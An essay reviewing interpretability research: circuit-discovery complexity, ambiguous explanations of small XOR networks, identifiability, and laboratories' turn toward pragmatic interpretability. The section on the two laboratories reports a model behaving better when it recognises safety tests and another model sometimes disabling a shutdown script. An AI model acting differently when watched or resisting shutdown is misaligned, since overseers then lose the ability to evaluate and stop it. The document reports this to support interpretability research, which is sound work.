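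In 2020 Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in computer systems. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. A researcher with full access to a language model can read its code and record every activation in a run. But the code is the same whatever the network has learned, so she cannot learn from it which algorithm training produced. Interpretability is largely an attempt to gain functional transparency from the other two kinds.

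Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest studying how a network comes about rather than how the trained network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of parameters. The code is much easier to understand than the trained network, and they think learning and development may likewise be easier to understand than the brains they produce. This approach can help explain why such networks learn to recognise objects at all, but it is less useful for auditing a particular model, because the same code can produce an honest model or one with a hidden objective, depending on the training data.

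Some of the information stored in a network may also have no short description. No formula gives each country's capital, so a complete account of how a model produces capitals has to include a list of countries and their capitals. The mechanism for looking up an entry could still be simple.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

If people can't follow all the arithmetic, perhaps a computer could search for the explanation. It couldn't try every possible set of components, because a network with 500 components has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, such sets. Some problems can be solved without trying every possibility. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked whether finding the explanation is one of them.

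Researchers have proved that, under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, no method can quickly find, for every network, the smallest circuit that reproduces a given behaviour. Many other versions of the problem are also hard, including some that consider only small circuits or accept an approximate answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, explain that existing methods therefore judge components individually instead of comparing whole circuits.

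Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Suppose that the whole network answers "Paris" and an empty one does not. If a researcher removes the 500 components in a fixed order, the answer must change at some point. She can find such a change in about nine tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range. She then has a circuit that still answers "Paris" and one component whose removal would change that answer, although the circuit may still contain hundreds of idle components.

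The hardness proofs cover the worst case for a simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron. Trained networks may be easier to search. But anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large model needs a reason to think that model is easier to search than the worst case.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues avoided the search problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, so it outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. They then read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 ways to do this per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

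An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have more than one reading. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and it computes

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 0.5)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

An output above 0.5 counts as yes.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To read h₁ as a logic gate, we have to decide which of its values count as "on". It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count, and an AND gate if only 2 does. We have the same choice for h₂, so we can say that h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND, or the reverse. Either way, the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR, and both readings fit every number in the table.

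An intervention can distinguish the two readings. We run the network on one 0 and one 1, but replace h₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If h₁ is the OR gate, it was already on, so the answer should still be yes. If h₁ is the AND gate, the swap turns it on, so the answer should become no. The output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is a yes, so the reading of h₁ as the AND gate is wrong.

The 45,543 readings only had to be consistent with the activations, so interventions might rule out many of them. But in a separate search, Méloux and colleagues required every swap to have the predicted effect. They looked for places in the network where either of two XOR algorithms might be running, and found 159 places that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it ran.

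These counts exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, since adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks at once, so they may be less ambiguous for their size than these networks, but nobody can count their circuit readings to check.

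### When do the data fix an explanation?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't work out what they are by measuring the sum again. We need another measurement, such as their difference, or an assumption, such as that they are equal.

Méloux and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a stated standard. If several meet it, more evidence of the same kind won't help, but researchers can look for a stricter test or a further assumption that would. A theory of identifiability would specify which explanations remain in what Joshi and colleagues call the "equivalence class" under each set of assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues provide one such result, proving that dictionaries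 converge if there is a single best one.

Adding the assumption that the simplest circuit is the right one did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They think a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction is more promising. It requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. They also warn that the assumptions needed for a unique explanation may be unrealistic.

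Researchers may not always need a unique explanation of a network. Physicists can describe a moving body using Lagrange's or Hamilton's form of mechanics, which posit different things but make identical predictions. Several explanations of a network do no harm if they agree about everything a researcher will ever do with it. The two readings of the small XOR network agree on every ordinary input, but a researcher who planned an edit using the wrong one would get the wrong result.

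### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering and now starts from what it wants to do with an explanation. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but could not say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for understanding. It learned more from tasks with measurable outcomes. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly did not.

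The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not provide a better direction than simpler methods. In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

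Researchers can avoid mistaking a better reconstruction score for better understanding by testing their methods on a measurable task. But success on the task may have little to do with the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn, for example, that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write down their intention to lie.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less.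 Another was that people increasingly need to know why a model has misbehaved, for instance after an attack on a real computer system. These reasons make interpretability more urgent, and they would still apply if full decomposition eventually proved possible.

### The case for the fuller programme

Nanda and colleagues think some of the field should still pursue ambitious research. One reply to their post argued that researchers can seldom say in advance what a major discovery will be useful for, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to outperform methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that does so will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

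A stronger reason to continue is that researchers have begun to pass a demanding test of understanding. Jonas and Kording suggested that someone understands a part of a system if she can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. Cammarata and others did this in 2021 by rewriting a large section of a neural network from scratch and splicing it back in. Tigges and colleagues tried something similar with language. They removed a neuron and had a model simulate its activity from a written description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable, although the figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

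Asking what a neuron adds to the output, rather than what activates it, can also make it easier to understand. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the model answers questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The name connects two subjects that otherwise look unrelated, but an automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

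Understanding every neuron would not be enough to understand a network. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what each transistor did, but explaining the processor also required knowing how the transistors formed adders, registers and a cycle of instructions. In larger language models, more neurons also matter for each word, as inneratom-ai found.

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write their descriptions, and Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on circuits at scale. Agents might eventually produce an account of every neuron in a model and how the neurons work together. No person could read the whole account, so it would also be opaque in Humphreys's sense. But a researcher could pick parts of it at random, derive untested predictions from them, and see how often the predictions failed.
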